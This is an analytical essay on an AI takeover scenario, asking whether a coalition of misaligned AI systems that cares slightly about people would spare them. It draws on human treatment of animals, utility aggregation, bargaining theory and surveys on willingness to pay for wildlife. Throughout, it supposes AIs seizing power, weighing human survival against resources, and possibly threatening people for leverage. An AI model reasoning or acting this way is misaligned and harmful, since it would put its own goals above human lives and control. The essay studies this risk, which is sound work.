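# How weak human concern for other species fares in collective human decisions, and what it predicts for AI systems that care slightly about people

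## Why human treatment of animals is used to predict how AI systems would treat people

Writers on artificial intelligence commonly use human treatment of animals as an analogy for how a much more powerful AI would treat people. That treatment is mixed. Countries that make it a crime to kill a rare bird or sell a tiger skin also raise hens, pigs and cattle on factory farms, which closely confine large numbers of animals to keep eggs, meat and milk cheap. The same citizens often pay for both, through their taxes and their groceries. A forecast based on only the protection or only the farming will be far too optimistic or far too pessimistic.

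Most of these citizens have slight concern for animals, meaning a real preference that another being fares well, but one too weak to justify large sacrifices. This concern sometimes leads to a great deal of protection and sometimes to almost none, and the reason is unclear.

Samuel Butler compared machines' future treatment of people to people's treatment of animals in June 1863, before computers existed. Butler, an Englishman then farming sheep in New Zealand and later a well-known novelist, made the comparison in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*, signed Cellarius. He predicted that machines would one day rule, and that people would become to them what horses and dogs are to people. He thought people might fare well under this arrangement, since they treat their own animals "on the whole, with great kindness", and machines would have a reason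 to be kind because they would depend on people to build, feed and mend them. He also claimed that meat-eating had added far more to the happiness of animals than it had taken away, which may have seemed plausible to someone who farmed sheep on open pasture. He nevertheless ended the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine.

Horses turned out to be a poor example. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, notes in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the horse population fell dramatically after the invention of the car. People had kept many horses because they were useful, and the smaller number that remain are there because some people like having them around. Butler's case for kindness rests on people being useful to machines, so it no longer holds once machines can build and repair each other. After that, people would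 have to rely on whatever concern the machines happened to have for them.

### The scenario

Suppose that several AI systems have goals their developers did not intend, and that together they hold nearly all power. They form a coalition, meaning that they agree on a joint plan, and at least one of them cares slightly about people. People are then weak agents, beings with wants of their own but no power to enforce them against whoever makes the decisions. What would happen to people in this situation?

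In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects that everyone would die if the AI systems did not care about people at all and nobody else gave them a reason to spare people. The deaths would probably be a by-product of industrial expansion on a scale that could boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials. But he guesses that sparing people would delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and that the delay would lose the AI systems well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Housing people in shelters while the rest of the biosphere is destroyed would use fewer resources than preserving the Earth, and keeping people only as digital copies of their brains might use something like a trillionth of the total. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the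 exact figures deserve little trust. Still, if they are roughly right, a concern too slight to noticeably change a household's spending could be enough to keep humanity alive.

The joint plan is an assumption that needs some defence. Tomasik argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that agents with different values who compete for power may each expect to do better from a compromise than from a winner-takes-all fight. AI systems might go further than human negotiators can by adopting a compromise utility function, a single set of goals that combines the members' goals with agreed weights. However, Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, regards catastrophic bargaining failure among AI systems as a danger that would remain even if every system were faithful to its developers' intentions.

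For people the difference could be large. Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research notes, lists an industrial race among AI systems that cannot coordinate as one of the cases in which a small motivation to spare people would fail, because any system that held back for their sake might lose a substantial share of the resources to its rivals. Assuming a coalition removes that race, so the assumption is fairly generous, though it leaves open whether one member's slight concern would survive the bargaining. The motivation could also fail if the systems were impatient, since a month's delay is a small sacrifice only for an agent that does not mind waiting. Greenblatt's remaining worry is that people and institutions almost never do a good job on tiny priorities unrelated to their main business, even when these need few resources, because arranging them takes more effort than anyone thinks it is worth.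 He suspects that AI systems in the middle of a huge expansion might manage better, and thinks outright neglect plausible but unlikely.

Humans are the comparison because they are the only known case of powerful minds making collective decisions about weaker ones. Wolves have power over deer, but they don't decide as a group how deer should be treated. Human conquests of other humans are closer in some ways, but the conquered could usually fight, trade or plead in a language the conquerors might learn. Animals can do very little of this, and any legal protection they get has to come from people who care about them or have a use for them. A single case is thin evidence, and Soares and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagree about whether we can infer anything from it about minds produced by training rather than evolution. A narrower question, which comes before that dispute, is what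 happens to slight concern when a whole group has to decide, in the one species where anyone can observe this.

### Three ways to measure slight concern

Two people can agree that humans "care a little" about animals and mean quantities that behave quite differently.

One measure of concern is the resource share, the fraction of its resources that an agent or group devotes to a given aim. A household that earns $60,000 a year and gives $60 to an animal shelter has a resource share of one thousandth for that aim. Christiano uses this measure in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he says that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year for the entire species. He thinks most human societies would pay far more than that for many marginal ends, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods that hardly anyone believes in. Slight concern looks ample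 by this measure, since Greenblatt estimates that human survival requires a resource share of less than a billionth.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky responds to the argument that an AI would spare the Earth because doing so would take so little of its resources. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky, so an AI that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors would lose that share of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77.18, the same share of a fortune he puts at $170 billion. Arnault surely would not send you the money just because you asked, but his refusal is weak evidence about how much of their resources people devote to an aim, because a person can spend thousands a year on an aim and still turn down one particular request.

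The refusal does reveal something about Arnault's marginal price, the most an agent will give up to prevent one particular harm. A shopper may pay fifty cents extra for eggs from uncaged hens but put the box back on the shelf when the difference is two dollars. If her salary doubles, her limit may stay where it was. If she instead set aside a thousandth of her income for hens, that amount would double with her salary. At the scale of the AI scenario, this distinction decides the outcome. Suppose that sparing people requires giving up one galaxy out of a billion. An agent that devotes a billionth of its resources to people will give up the galaxy, but an agent with a fixed marginal price will compare people's survival with the enormous number of other things it could do with a galaxy, and may well decline. Which description fits depends largely on whether the agent's other wants have diminishing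 returns, meaning that each further unit of a good adds less value than the one before.

The weakest form of concern works only as a tie-breaker between otherwise equal options. A driver has two roads home that take the same time, and in spring she chooses the one where no toads cross. If that road took five minutes longer, she would take the other and drive over the toads. She could still honestly report in a survey that she cares about toads. AI systems with this sort of concern would spare people only if doing so required no sacrifice, and on Greenblatt's account it would delay them. Much of the difficulty in interpreting human evidence arises because the driver, the shopper and the donor can all truthfully say "I care about animals."

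### What the concern is for

Concern can also be for the survival of a species, the welfare of its individual members, or what those members themselves want.

Cattle show that a species can survive even when people give little weight to what its members want. Few large mammals are safer from extinction, since people raise cattle on every inhabited continent. Yet farmers usually take a dairy cow's calf away soon after birth and send her to slaughter when her milk yield falls, many years before she would die of old age. The aurochs, the wild ox from which people bred cattle, died out in the seventeenth century, and breeders have reshaped its surviving descendants for human purposes. The position of cattle is not guaranteed either. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that people keep cows partly because nobody yet knows how to rearrange the same matter into something more useful,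 and that the cow population might collapse if laboratory-grown meat succeeds.

Even conservation, which is meant to benefit wild species, often loses to other human goals. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, published by Yudkowsky and Soares on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, the companion to their book on AI risk, describes the human drive to preserve nature as spotty. People rally to save pandas while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog die out with little notice, and many people would gladly be rid of the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that humans with better technology would leave nature as it is. Humans would probably alter the screwworm fly, whose larvae eat living flesh, so that it at least caused its host less pain. An AI with a comparable fondness for humanity might preserve humanity but change it, for example by removing loneliness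 or music.

Making an AI care about what people want is not a simple safeguard either. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* site, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that grants every wish within a small energy budget until somebody wishes for the end of humanity, and another that holds people to the values of the 2020s forever. These illustrations, which they do not present as predictions, show that "caring about what people want" can be read in many ways, but not how likely the bad readings are. Unlike cattle, people can also object in words, so an AI that gave any weight to their wants could ask them and stop when they said no.

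These distinctions affect even the main forecasts. Greenblatt's estimates of deaths in the Redwood Research notes include anyone an AI changes, without informed consent, in a way that person would consider as bad as death. The estimates also include anyone whose brain is copied into a computer, if that person would reject this on reflection. A forecaster who asked only whether human beings still existed could expect the same events and report a much lower figure.

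### How people decide together

Surveys measure concern before any group procedure has acted on it, and respondents give up little by answering generously. Experiments can put the same choice to people alone and in groups, which isolates the effect of the decision rule (the procedure that turns individual choices into a group outcome), though the stakes are usually small. Worldwide counts of money, land and animals record the outcomes of people's actual decisions, but they combine the effects of all the decision rules.

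The most common way people collectively decide how animals are treated is through separate purchases. Each shopper chooses alone, and the market adds up the results. Sales records can show what people will pay for an animal's welfare when one purchase changes very little, but not what the same people would accept if everybody had to pay at the same time. AI systems that acted independently of one another after taking power would be in roughly the same position as these shoppers.

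A vote on banning cages for hens binds everyone, including those on the losing side. The result can show how many people favour a protection when everyone will share its cost. But a single vote hardly ever changes the outcome, so a voter can support the ban at almost no cost to herself, and she may still buy eggs from caged hens.

In a legislature, a few hundred representatives bargain with one another while farmers, developers and conservation groups lobby them. The resulting statutes can show how far a weak but widespread preference is satisfied when it conflicts with a strong one that few people hold. Legislative bargaining is probably the closest human parallel to a coalition of AI systems negotiating a joint plan on which people, like hens under our laws, would have no vote. A large difference is that legislators answer to voters.

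Administration comes afterwards, when an agency decides which species to list, which farms to inspect and which building projects may go ahead. Its records can show how much of a promised protection remains when officials have to apply it case by case, with a limited budget and objections from landowners. They can also show that a strict rule still protects an obscure fish long after most of the public has forgotten the fish exists.

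## What theory predicts for a weak preference when a group decides

Even a person deciding alone, with no vote or negotiation, may never act on a weak preference. Whether she does depends on how she weighs it against her other wants.

### One decider with two wants

A hypothetical landowner has 100 hectares and likes both wheat and meadow. Each hectare of wheat is worth 10 to her and each hectare of meadow is worth 1, however much of either she already has. Economists call such returns linear. Moving a hectare from wheat to meadow would lose her 9, so she plants wheat on all 100. This is a corner solution, an optimum in which everything goes to one aim and nothing to the others. If the ground were too wet for wheat, she would keep all of it as meadow, so meadow gets nothing only because she wants wheat more and both need the same land.

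The outcome changes if both wants have diminishing returns. Suppose the value of each use grows with the logarithm of its area, so that every doubling of the area adds the same amount of value. She then maximises

10 × ln(wheat) + 1 × ln(meadow)

and the best division gives each use a share of the land equal to its share of the total weight. Wheat gets ten elevenths, about 91 hectares, and meadow gets the other 9. If she inherits another 900 hectares, the meadow grows to about 91. In the same way, an aim with one millionth of the total weight would receive one millionth of the resources at any level of wealth.

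Other curves give different results. If value grows with the square root of the amount, which is a milder form of diminishing returns, each aim gets resources in proportion to the square of its weight. An aim with a millionth of the weight gets about a trillionth of the resources. Curves that flatten faster than the logarithm give a weak aim a larger share of the resources than its share of the weight.

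The outcome also depends on which want has diminishing returns. Suppose each hectare of wheat is still worth 10, however much the landowner plants, while the value of meadow is 50 × ln(meadow). She adds meadow until another hectare of it is worth no more than a hectare of wheat, which happens at 5 hectares. She keeps 5 hectares of meadow whether she owns 100 hectares or 100,000, so although she does care about meadows, their share of her land shrinks towards zero as she gets richer. If instead wheat is worth 50 × ln(wheat) and each hectare of meadow is worth 1, she plants 50 hectares of wheat and leaves the rest as meadow, however much land she owns, so a weak want can end up with nearly everything if the strong one has diminishing returns.

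### When the weak want is all-or-nothing

The calculation is simpler when the outcome is all-or-nothing, like a species' survival, than when it is a matter of degree, like how much meadow a landowner keeps. Suppose everything else an AI system wants is worth 1 in total, it values people's survival at *w*, and it loses a fraction *c* of the other value by sparing them. The system gets 1 if people die and 1 − *c* + *w* if they live, so it spares them whenever *w* is greater than *c*.

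A system that gives saving people a weight of one millionth cares about them so slightly that it would be indifferent between saving them for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of getting everything else it wants. Yet if value is proportional to resources, that weight is more than a thousand times larger than needed to justify saving them, because Greenblatt estimated that doing so would take less than a billionth of the available resources.

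Impatience can reverse this result. A system that discounts the future at 1 percent a year loses about 0.08 percent of its total value by waiting one month, so it would accept the delay only if *w* were at least about 800 times larger than a millionth.

If *w* is zero, even the smallest sacrifice is too large, which was the point of Yudkowsky's comparison with Arnault. He adds in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that if Arnault gave $77 to each of a series of random things, he would run out of money before reaching three billion of them, and there are many more possible things than that. An AI that spread tiny amounts of its resources over a vast number of aims would probably miss people too, unless its goals specifically included them.

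A commenter on the Redwood Research notes imagines an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1, a star controlled by humans as a gain of 10, and a star used for its own purposes as a gain of 1,000. Eight billion deaths then count for much more than the solar system but much less than all the stars the AI could reach. The commenter concludes that such an AI would slow its expansion to keep people alive, but would give them nothing beyond what they needed to survive. I doubt the numbers support even that conclusion.

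Eight billion people divided by 1,000 is eight million, so this AI would give up at most eight million stars for humanity. A galaxy like ours has about a hundred billion stars. If the delay made the AI lose one galaxy out of a billion, it would lose more than ten thousand times what it thinks people are worth, so it would let them die.

### Peaches and apples

Another reader of Greenblatt's notes raised the general objection with an example about fruit. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of her fruit budget on apples. Even if she likes some variety, she may be satisfied with her five favourite fruits and never buy her tenth favourite. The reader thought an AI would weigh people against a galaxy in the same way. On this view, small motivations fail by default and matter only in a mind with some extra feature, such as strongly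 diminishing returns on everything else it wants.

The tenth fruit shows that diminishing returns alone may not be enough for a weak want to get something. With a pure logarithm, the value per unit of a good rises without limit as the amount approaches zero, so every want gets something. Suppose instead that the shopper's value is ln(1 + peaches) + 0.01 × ln(1 + apples). Her first apple adds value at a rate of only 0.01, and another peach adds more than that until she has 99 peaches. She buys no apples on an ordinary budget, but she would if she were very rich, and the share she spends on them would approach 1 percent as her budget grew.

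Greenblatt replied that by a tiny motivation he means caring enough to spend between a trillionth and a billionth of one's resources, even after learning that one is extremely rich. He said he was not assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety. He would call the shopper's attitude to apples a slight preference, and he accepts that an AI with only a slight preference for keeping people alive might let them die for the sake of a galaxy. As evidence that people often have tiny motivations in his sense, he says that even fairly utilitarian people probably would not kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy.

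Critics in the same discussion thought that caring in proportion to wealth describes some human behaviour but is a poor fit for AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. One critic suspected that Greenblatt expected such systems to inherit scope insensitivity, the tendency to value a large benefit hardly more than a small one of the same kind.

The two sides agree about the arithmetic but disagree about whether *w* behaves like a share of resources or like a fixed marginal rate of exchange. Greenblatt's definition makes his conclusion nearly automatic, since an agent that will spend a billionth of its resources on people would also do something for them that takes less. The definition leaves open how likely such a motivation is. His galaxy example is also weaker than it looks, because someone who refuses to kill for a galaxy may be following a rule against killing,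 and people can follow that rule strictly while spending very little to save strangers.

The reader with the fruit also worried about plans with many steps. A system that favours sparing people when asked for a quick choice might have to make that choice repeatedly while carrying out a plan. If it chose to spare them with probability 0.9 at each of 50 steps, and a single lapse would kill them, they would survive only about 0.5 percent of the time. This model treats each step as a fresh and noisy choice, so it may understate the chance of survival if the system can commit itself to a plan.

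### Adding up the members' preferences

A coalition has to combine several sets of wants. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved that under fairly mild conditions there is only one form the combination can take. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives three conditions:

- Each member ranks gambles by their expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and then added up.
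- The group ranks gambles in the same way.
- If every member thinks A at least as good as B, so does the group, and if at least one member also thinks A strictly better, the group thinks so too. Economists call this a Pareto condition.

If all three hold, a weighted sum of the members' utilities represents the group's ranking:

group utility = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ

where *u*₁ is the utility of the first member, *a*₁ is that member's weight, and so on. A compromise utility function that met these conditions would have this form.

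In a hypothetical coalition of ten AI systems, each member has a weight of one tenth and values their joint plan at 1. Sparing people would reduce the plan's value to each member by half a millionth. A member that cares about people gains one millionth if people survive, and a member that doesn't care gains nothing.

If all ten members care, the average gain is one millionth, which is twice the average loss, and humans survive. If only one cares, the average gain falls to one ten-millionth, a fifth of the average loss, and humans die. Six caring members are enough to save humans, and five produce an exact tie. A lone caring member would have spared people if it had decided alone, but in the group its gain of one millionth is smaller than the ten members' combined loss of five millionths.

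In a coalition of this kind, a lone member that cares about people can save humanity only if the weight of its concern exceeds the share of resources needed multiplied by the number of members. If that share is a billionth, Greenblatt's upper figure, a single member with a weight of one millionth could save humanity in a coalition of several hundred. Another member that wanted people dead just as weakly would cancel out its concern.

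Giving members equal weights also requires choosing a scale for each member's utility. As Greaves notes, a utility function has no natural unit. Multiplying all of a member's numbers by ten describes the same preferences but makes that member count ten times as much in the sum. The example avoids this problem by fixing everyone's value for the joint plan at 1, and a real coalition would have to agree on some such convention. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) derives equal weights from conditions that go beyond Harsanyi's result. It also shows that requiring a weighted sum rules out little by itself, because if the members' preferences are diverse enough, some linear combination can express any consistent group preference over the available options.

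Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that a sum of such utilities need not be a sum of well-being, and Greaves defends Harsanyi against them. The dispute matters for ethics but much less for a forecast, because the coalition's plan depends on its members' preferences, whether or not those track their well-being.

Real groups also sometimes break the Pareto condition. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2025) considers a group that may choose an option everyone considers no better than another, as long as the group's own loss is at most some small amount ε. He proves that the group's utility then stays within ε/2 of a weighted sum, so for most purposes a nearly consistent group behaves nearly as Harsanyi described. But a very weak preference can be smaller than ε. When all ten members of the coalition care, sparing people is better for the group by only half a millionth,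 so a larger ε would allow it to let people die against every member's wishes. This is a precise version of Greenblatt's worry that organisations rarely get around to their tiniest priorities.

### Bargaining

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine each member's weight, and a member who could refuse to sign the agreement would reject some weights. Suppose two AI systems each want resources for their own projects, with linear returns. If the group maximizes the sum of their utilities with weights of 0.51 and 0.49, it gives everything to the system with 0.51, a corner solution. The other system would do better by holding out or fighting.

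Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, offered a solution for two parties who can each walk away. It picks the agreement that maximises the product of their gains, where a party's gain is how much better it does than it would with no agreement. If either party gains nothing the product is zero, so neither can end up with nothing while the other takes everything. Nash derived the rule from four requirements:

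- No other feasible agreement is better for both parties.
- Parties in identical positions get identical gains.
- Changing the units of either party's utility does not change the agreement.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen does not change it either.

Suppose two systems divide one unit of resources, and both get zero if they fail to agree. Sparing people uses 0.01 of the unit. One system values people's survival as much as 0.05 units of resources, and the other doesn't care. If they let people die, each gets 0.5, and the product of the values they get is 0.25. If they spare people, 0.99 units remain, and the caring system gets an extra 0.05 in value, for a total of 1.04. The product is then largest when each gets 0.52 in value, which makes it 0.2704. Because sparing people gives the larger product, people survive, and the caring system gets 0.47 of the resources while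 the other gets 0.52.

Both systems are 0.02 better off than if they had let people die. The caring system gave up 0.03 units of resources for something that took only 0.01 to provide, and the indifferent one kept the difference. Concern therefore gives others something to sell. But a system that knows its partner cares about people could also threaten those people to get a better deal, and Greenblatt's Redwood Research notes list threats among the unlikely reasons that an AI might set out to harm people.

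The group would also spare people if it used the weighted sum with equal weights, because 0.05 is more than 0.01. One caring member succeeds in this example but fails in the coalition of ten because the resources here are divisible, so the caring system can compensate the other for its loss. In the coalition of ten, every member suffered the full loss on a shared plan, and the lone caring member cared too little to compensate the other nine.

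The exact split depends on the bargaining rule. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique agreement, one that differs from Nash's. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gotten. In this example the caring system could get at most 1.04 and the other at most 1, so the resources split about 0.48 to 0.51. Humans survive under both solutions. The split also shifts if one system would do better than the other in a fight, but people still survive as long as the caring system has enough to trade for their survival.

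### Majority votes and separate action

In a majority vote, the strength of a preference makes no difference. Suppose three members of the coalition of ten value people's survival at one hundredth of the whole plan, the other seven don't care, and each of the ten would lose five ten-millionths of the plan if people survived. The vote would be seven to three against people, although the three would gain about 6,000 times as much as all ten would lose. But a weak concern can win a vote if it is widespread. If six members care just enough to accept the loss, people survive, even if the other four would lose a great deal.

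When a group must decide unanimously, one member who cares about people can veto harming them, but one indifferent member can also block a rescue. Whether people survive therefore depends on whether they are safe if the group fails to agree.

The members might also make no joint decision. Suppose each of ten members owns a plot of wild land. Using a plot is worth 3 to its owner, and preserving any plot is worth 1 to every member, including the owner. Each owner compares a gain of 3 with a personal loss of 1 and uses the plot. All ten plots are used, and each member ends up with 3. If they had preserved every plot, each would have ended up with 10, so a ban on using the plots would pass by ten votes to none.

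Each member in this example would truthfully tell a survey that the plots should remain wild, vote for the ban, and keep using her own plot until the ban took effect. This isn't hypocrisy, because by stopping alone she would save only one plot out of ten and give up more than saving it was worth to her.

It is less dangerous for members of a group to act separately when one willing member can provide protection alone. A land trust can protect a forest by buying it, even if the rest of the country doesn't care about it. An AI system that controlled its own resources might shelter people by itself, as long as the other systems left the shelter alone. But if people could survive only if every system held back from expanding, one indifferent system would be enough to kill them.

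### Organised interests and cheap votes

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with a lot at stake often defeats a much larger group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a hen-welfare law would cost 1,000 egg producers $50,000 each and be worth $2 to each of 100 million households. The households would gain $200 million in total, and the producers would lose $50 million. Each producer still has good reason to pay for a lobbyist, while a household has little reason even to write a letter, since that takes more than $2 worth of effort. Each household can also free ride, which means benefiting from the law without helping to pass it.

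Olson thought that large groups usually organise only if they can offer members something that outsiders don't get, such as insurance or a magazine, or if they can force people to join. He expected small groups to do better, because a single member may gain enough to pay for the whole effort. His theory doesn't easily explain why many people give money to animal charities and get little in return except the satisfaction of giving. Even so, hens are at a disadvantage, because their protection depends on a large group of people who each care slightly. A coalition of ten AI systems would be a small group in Olson's sense, so free riding might be less of a problem for them than for millions of shoppers.

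The philosopher Loren Lomasky and the economist Geoffrey Brennan gave a different account of voting in *Democracy and Decision* (1993). Suppose a ban on hen cages would raise a household's food bill by $100 a year, and the chance that one vote decides the result is one in a million. Voting for the ban then has an expected cost of a hundredth of a cent a year. If the voter gets even a little satisfaction from siding with the hens, she will vote for the ban, much as a fan cheers for a team without expecting to affect the score. When she buys cage-free eggs at the supermarket, she has to pay the whole extra price.

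Expressive voting and the example of the ten plots both predict a vote-buy gap, the difference between the share of people who vote to ban a product and the share who avoid buying it. But the owners of the plots want the ban to pass, and would still vote for it if they knew their vote would decide the outcome. An expressive voter might not, because her vote would then cost her $100 instead of a fraction of a cent. An AI system in a small coalition would often decide the outcome, so if it showed concern for people only when doing so required almost no sacrifice, it might not show any there.

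### Predictions that the evidence can test

If people's concern for animals works like a share of their wealth, spending on animals should rise roughly in line with income. If it works like a fixed amount, richer people and countries should spend a smaller fraction of what they have. Surveys can also show whether people offer more money to save more animals, but offers that hardly change with the number could reflect either scope insensitivity or a fixed budget for the whole cause.

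Because slight concern for other species competes with people's other wants, worldwide counts should clearly show it protecting species on land nobody wants for anything else, and often failing on land that could grow food. For all-or-nothing protections, each person's support should hold up as they have to give up more, then drop sharply at a point that differs from person to person.

Comparisons between decision rules are more informative, because they can hold people's concern roughly constant. The same public should protect farm animals more through ballot measures than through its purchases. If Olson is right, it should also protect them more through ballot measures than through legislatures, where producers can lobby, and the difference should be largest where the producers are few and well organised. A law that forbids officials from considering costs should protect even obscure species,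 until the costs fall on a group strong enough to get the law changed or its enforcement weakened.

It is harder to tell expressive voting from a sincere wish to bind everyone, because both can produce the same election results. Experimenters can separate them by varying the chance that one person's vote decides the outcome while keeping the harm and the payment the same. If support for the animal falls as that chance rises, some of the votes were expressive. If support stays level, the voters probably did want to bind everyone.

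## What surveys show about how much people care for animals and wild species

Large majorities tell pollsters that they want better treatment for animals. People give up nothing by saying this, so questions that make them weigh animals against money, other causes or human lives give a better idea of how strong their concern is before any group decision.

### Polls on farm animals and endangered species

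Opinium polled 2,050 UK adults from 24 to 26 June 2026, in a survey covered by the Conservative Animal Welfare Foundation's *CAWF National Polling Report 2026*. Opinium's *Public attitudes to farm animal welfare* reports that 87 percent thought it important to protect the welfare of farmed animals and 70 percent backed stronger welfare laws, but only one in six put farm animal welfare among the government's five highest priorities. Most of these people probably meant both answers. Respondents could call animal welfare important without ranking anything else lower, but with only five priorities to pick, they had to weigh it against issues such as hospitals and wages.

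American majorities are just as large. The 2025 study *Public Acceptability Of Standard U.S. Animal Agriculture Practices* found that between 71 and 85 percent of respondents called each of twelve standard farming practices unacceptable. Battery cages drew the most disapproval, at 85 percent, although about 60 percent of American laying hens live in them. Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates, ran the study and recruited its 1,049 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Sentient's *More Than 71% of Americans Oppose Common Factory Farming Practices* explains that the survey had a neutral title, "Opinions on Farming Practices", so as not to attract mainly people with strong views.

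Many people who answer these surveys had not heard of the practice they are asked about. In March 2026 the ASPCA, an American animal charity, commissioned a survey of 1,000 people who buy animal products. It asked about the killing of newly hatched male chicks, which egg producers have no use for. Of those surveyed, 78 percent had not known what happens to the chicks, but 79 percent agreed that the United States should "catch up to France and Germany" and ban the practice. If the question used those words, the wording encouraged people to agree.

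Public support is high and steady for the US Endangered Species Act of 1973, which protects plants and animals that the government lists as at risk of extinction. Vucetich (2025), in *Support for the US Endangered Species Act Is High and Steady*, compared six studies over 29 years and found support of about 84 percent throughout. NPCA's *National Poll Shows American Public, Hunters Largely United* (2026) describes a YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans and 300 hunters, conducted from 9 to 22 June 2026. NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported that 85 percent in that poll supported the Act's protections for species in national parks. Support for protecting wolves is also high, even though they kill livestock. Wolf Conservation Center's *Survey Finds Strong Support for Continued Wolf Protections Across United States* (2025) reports 78 percent support for keeping gray wolves under the Act, from a survey of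 over 1,000 people in July and August 2025.

The majority shrinks when the question mentions a sacrifice. YouGov's *Over half (57%) of Americans say that endangered species should be given* reports a poll from when the first Trump administration proposed letting officials consider the economic impact of protecting a species. Asked which should carry more weight, 57 percent of Americans chose endangered species and 20 percent chose economic development. The sponsor's choice of words matters too. *Poll Shows Support for Change to Endangered Species Act* (Davis, 2015) reports that the Farm Bureau, which represents farmers, cited a poll in which 63 percent wanted to "modernize" the Act, a goal that a rancher and a conservationist could both support while wanting opposite changes.

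### What people say they would pay

Economists measure the strength of such preferences with contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something that has no market price. The interviewer describes a programme, such as guarding nests, and explains how households would pay for it, perhaps through higher taxes. In the open-ended form, respondents name the most they would pay. In the referendum form, the interviewer offers each respondent one randomly chosen price and asks for a yes or no. If 80 percent say yes at $10, half at $40 and 10 percent at $200, the median household would pay up to $40.

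*The Total Economic Value of Threatened, Endangered and Rare Species* (Richardson and Loomis, 2009) combined 67 estimates from 31 studies. In 2006 dollars, households would on average pay about $8 a year to protect the striped shiner, a small fish, $39 for the bald eagle and $65 for the northern spotted owl. The eagle's $39 is less than a thousandth of a $60,000 household income. That share reflects slight concern by ordinary standards, but it is hundreds of thousands of times larger than the billionth that Greenblatt thinks human survival would require.

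However, these sums can't all be right. The Act protects more than 1,600 American species, and a household that paid $20 a year for each would spend over $32,000 a year. Respondents asked about only one species probably offer much of what they would give to wildlife in general.

Offers would rise in proportion to income if people gave wild species a fixed share of their resources, and would stay flat if they gave a fixed sum. Jacobsen and Hanley (2009), in *Are There Income Effects on Global Willingness to Pay for Biodiversity Conservation?*, pooled 46 contingent valuation studies from around the world. People with higher incomes offered more, but a 10 percent rise in income went with a rise of only about 4 percent in the offer. Concern for wild species therefore seems to lie somewhere between the two models. If the same relation held at any level of wealth, a person who became a million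 times richer would offer about 250 times as much, and the share she offered would fall by a factor of about 4,000. If she started from the eagle's share, she would still offer more than a billionth. This extrapolates far beyond the wealth of anyone observed, and the studies mostly compare different people rather than following the same people as they get richer.

*Citizens, Consumers and Farm Animal Welfare* (Clark and colleagues, 2017) pooled 54 studies of willingness to pay for farm animal welfare. The studies covered different products and currencies, so Clark and colleagues put the results on a common scale. They found a premium of about 0.6 standard deviations, which they called small. In a March 2023 survey for the ASPCA, 82 percent of Americans who buy pet food said they would pay up to 10 percent more for better treatment of the animals that go into it, but only 52 percent said they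 would pay 15 percent more. We would expect such a steep fall if many people had similar limits on what they would pay.

All of these figures measure what animals are worth to people. Economists could add a hen's own well-being separately, but Lusk and Norwood (2011), in *Animal Welfare Economics*, warn that this risks double-counting when people are altruistic towards animals, because an improvement in the hen's life would count once for the hen and again for the person who is glad about it.

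### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off the coast of Alaska. Economists working for the state used contingent valuation to estimate the loss to Americans who would never go there, and arrived at $2.8 billion. Exxon sponsored research by critics of the method, and one of the resulting studies became the standard example of scope insensitivity.

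Desvousges and colleagues (1993), in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, questioned about 1,200 people at shopping malls in Atlanta. Respondents read that migrating waterfowl were dying in open ponds of waste oil, and that wire netting over the ponds would prevent it. One group read that the netting would save 2,000 birds a year, a second group 20,000 and a third 200,000. Each person named the most their household would pay each year, in higher prices, for the netting. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, which works out to 4 cents a bird in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the third.

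Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, thought that respondents pictured a single exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and named a sum that expressed how bad the picture made them feel. The picture is the same for any number of birds. Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing Public Goods*, had proposed that people who answer such questions are buying moral satisfaction. On this reading, $80 is roughly what a person considers a decent contribution to a good cause, and someone who had just offered it for the netting might offer little for the next bird programme.

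Defenders of contingent valuation blamed the survey. The respondents were shoppers who had to invent a figure, which even careful people find hard. The questionnaire also described 2,000 deaths as "much less than 1%" of the whole waterfowl population, 20,000 as "less than 1%" and 200,000 as "about 2%". Someone who cared about the survival of the population, and not about each duck, could reasonably and consistently have treated all three as small losses.

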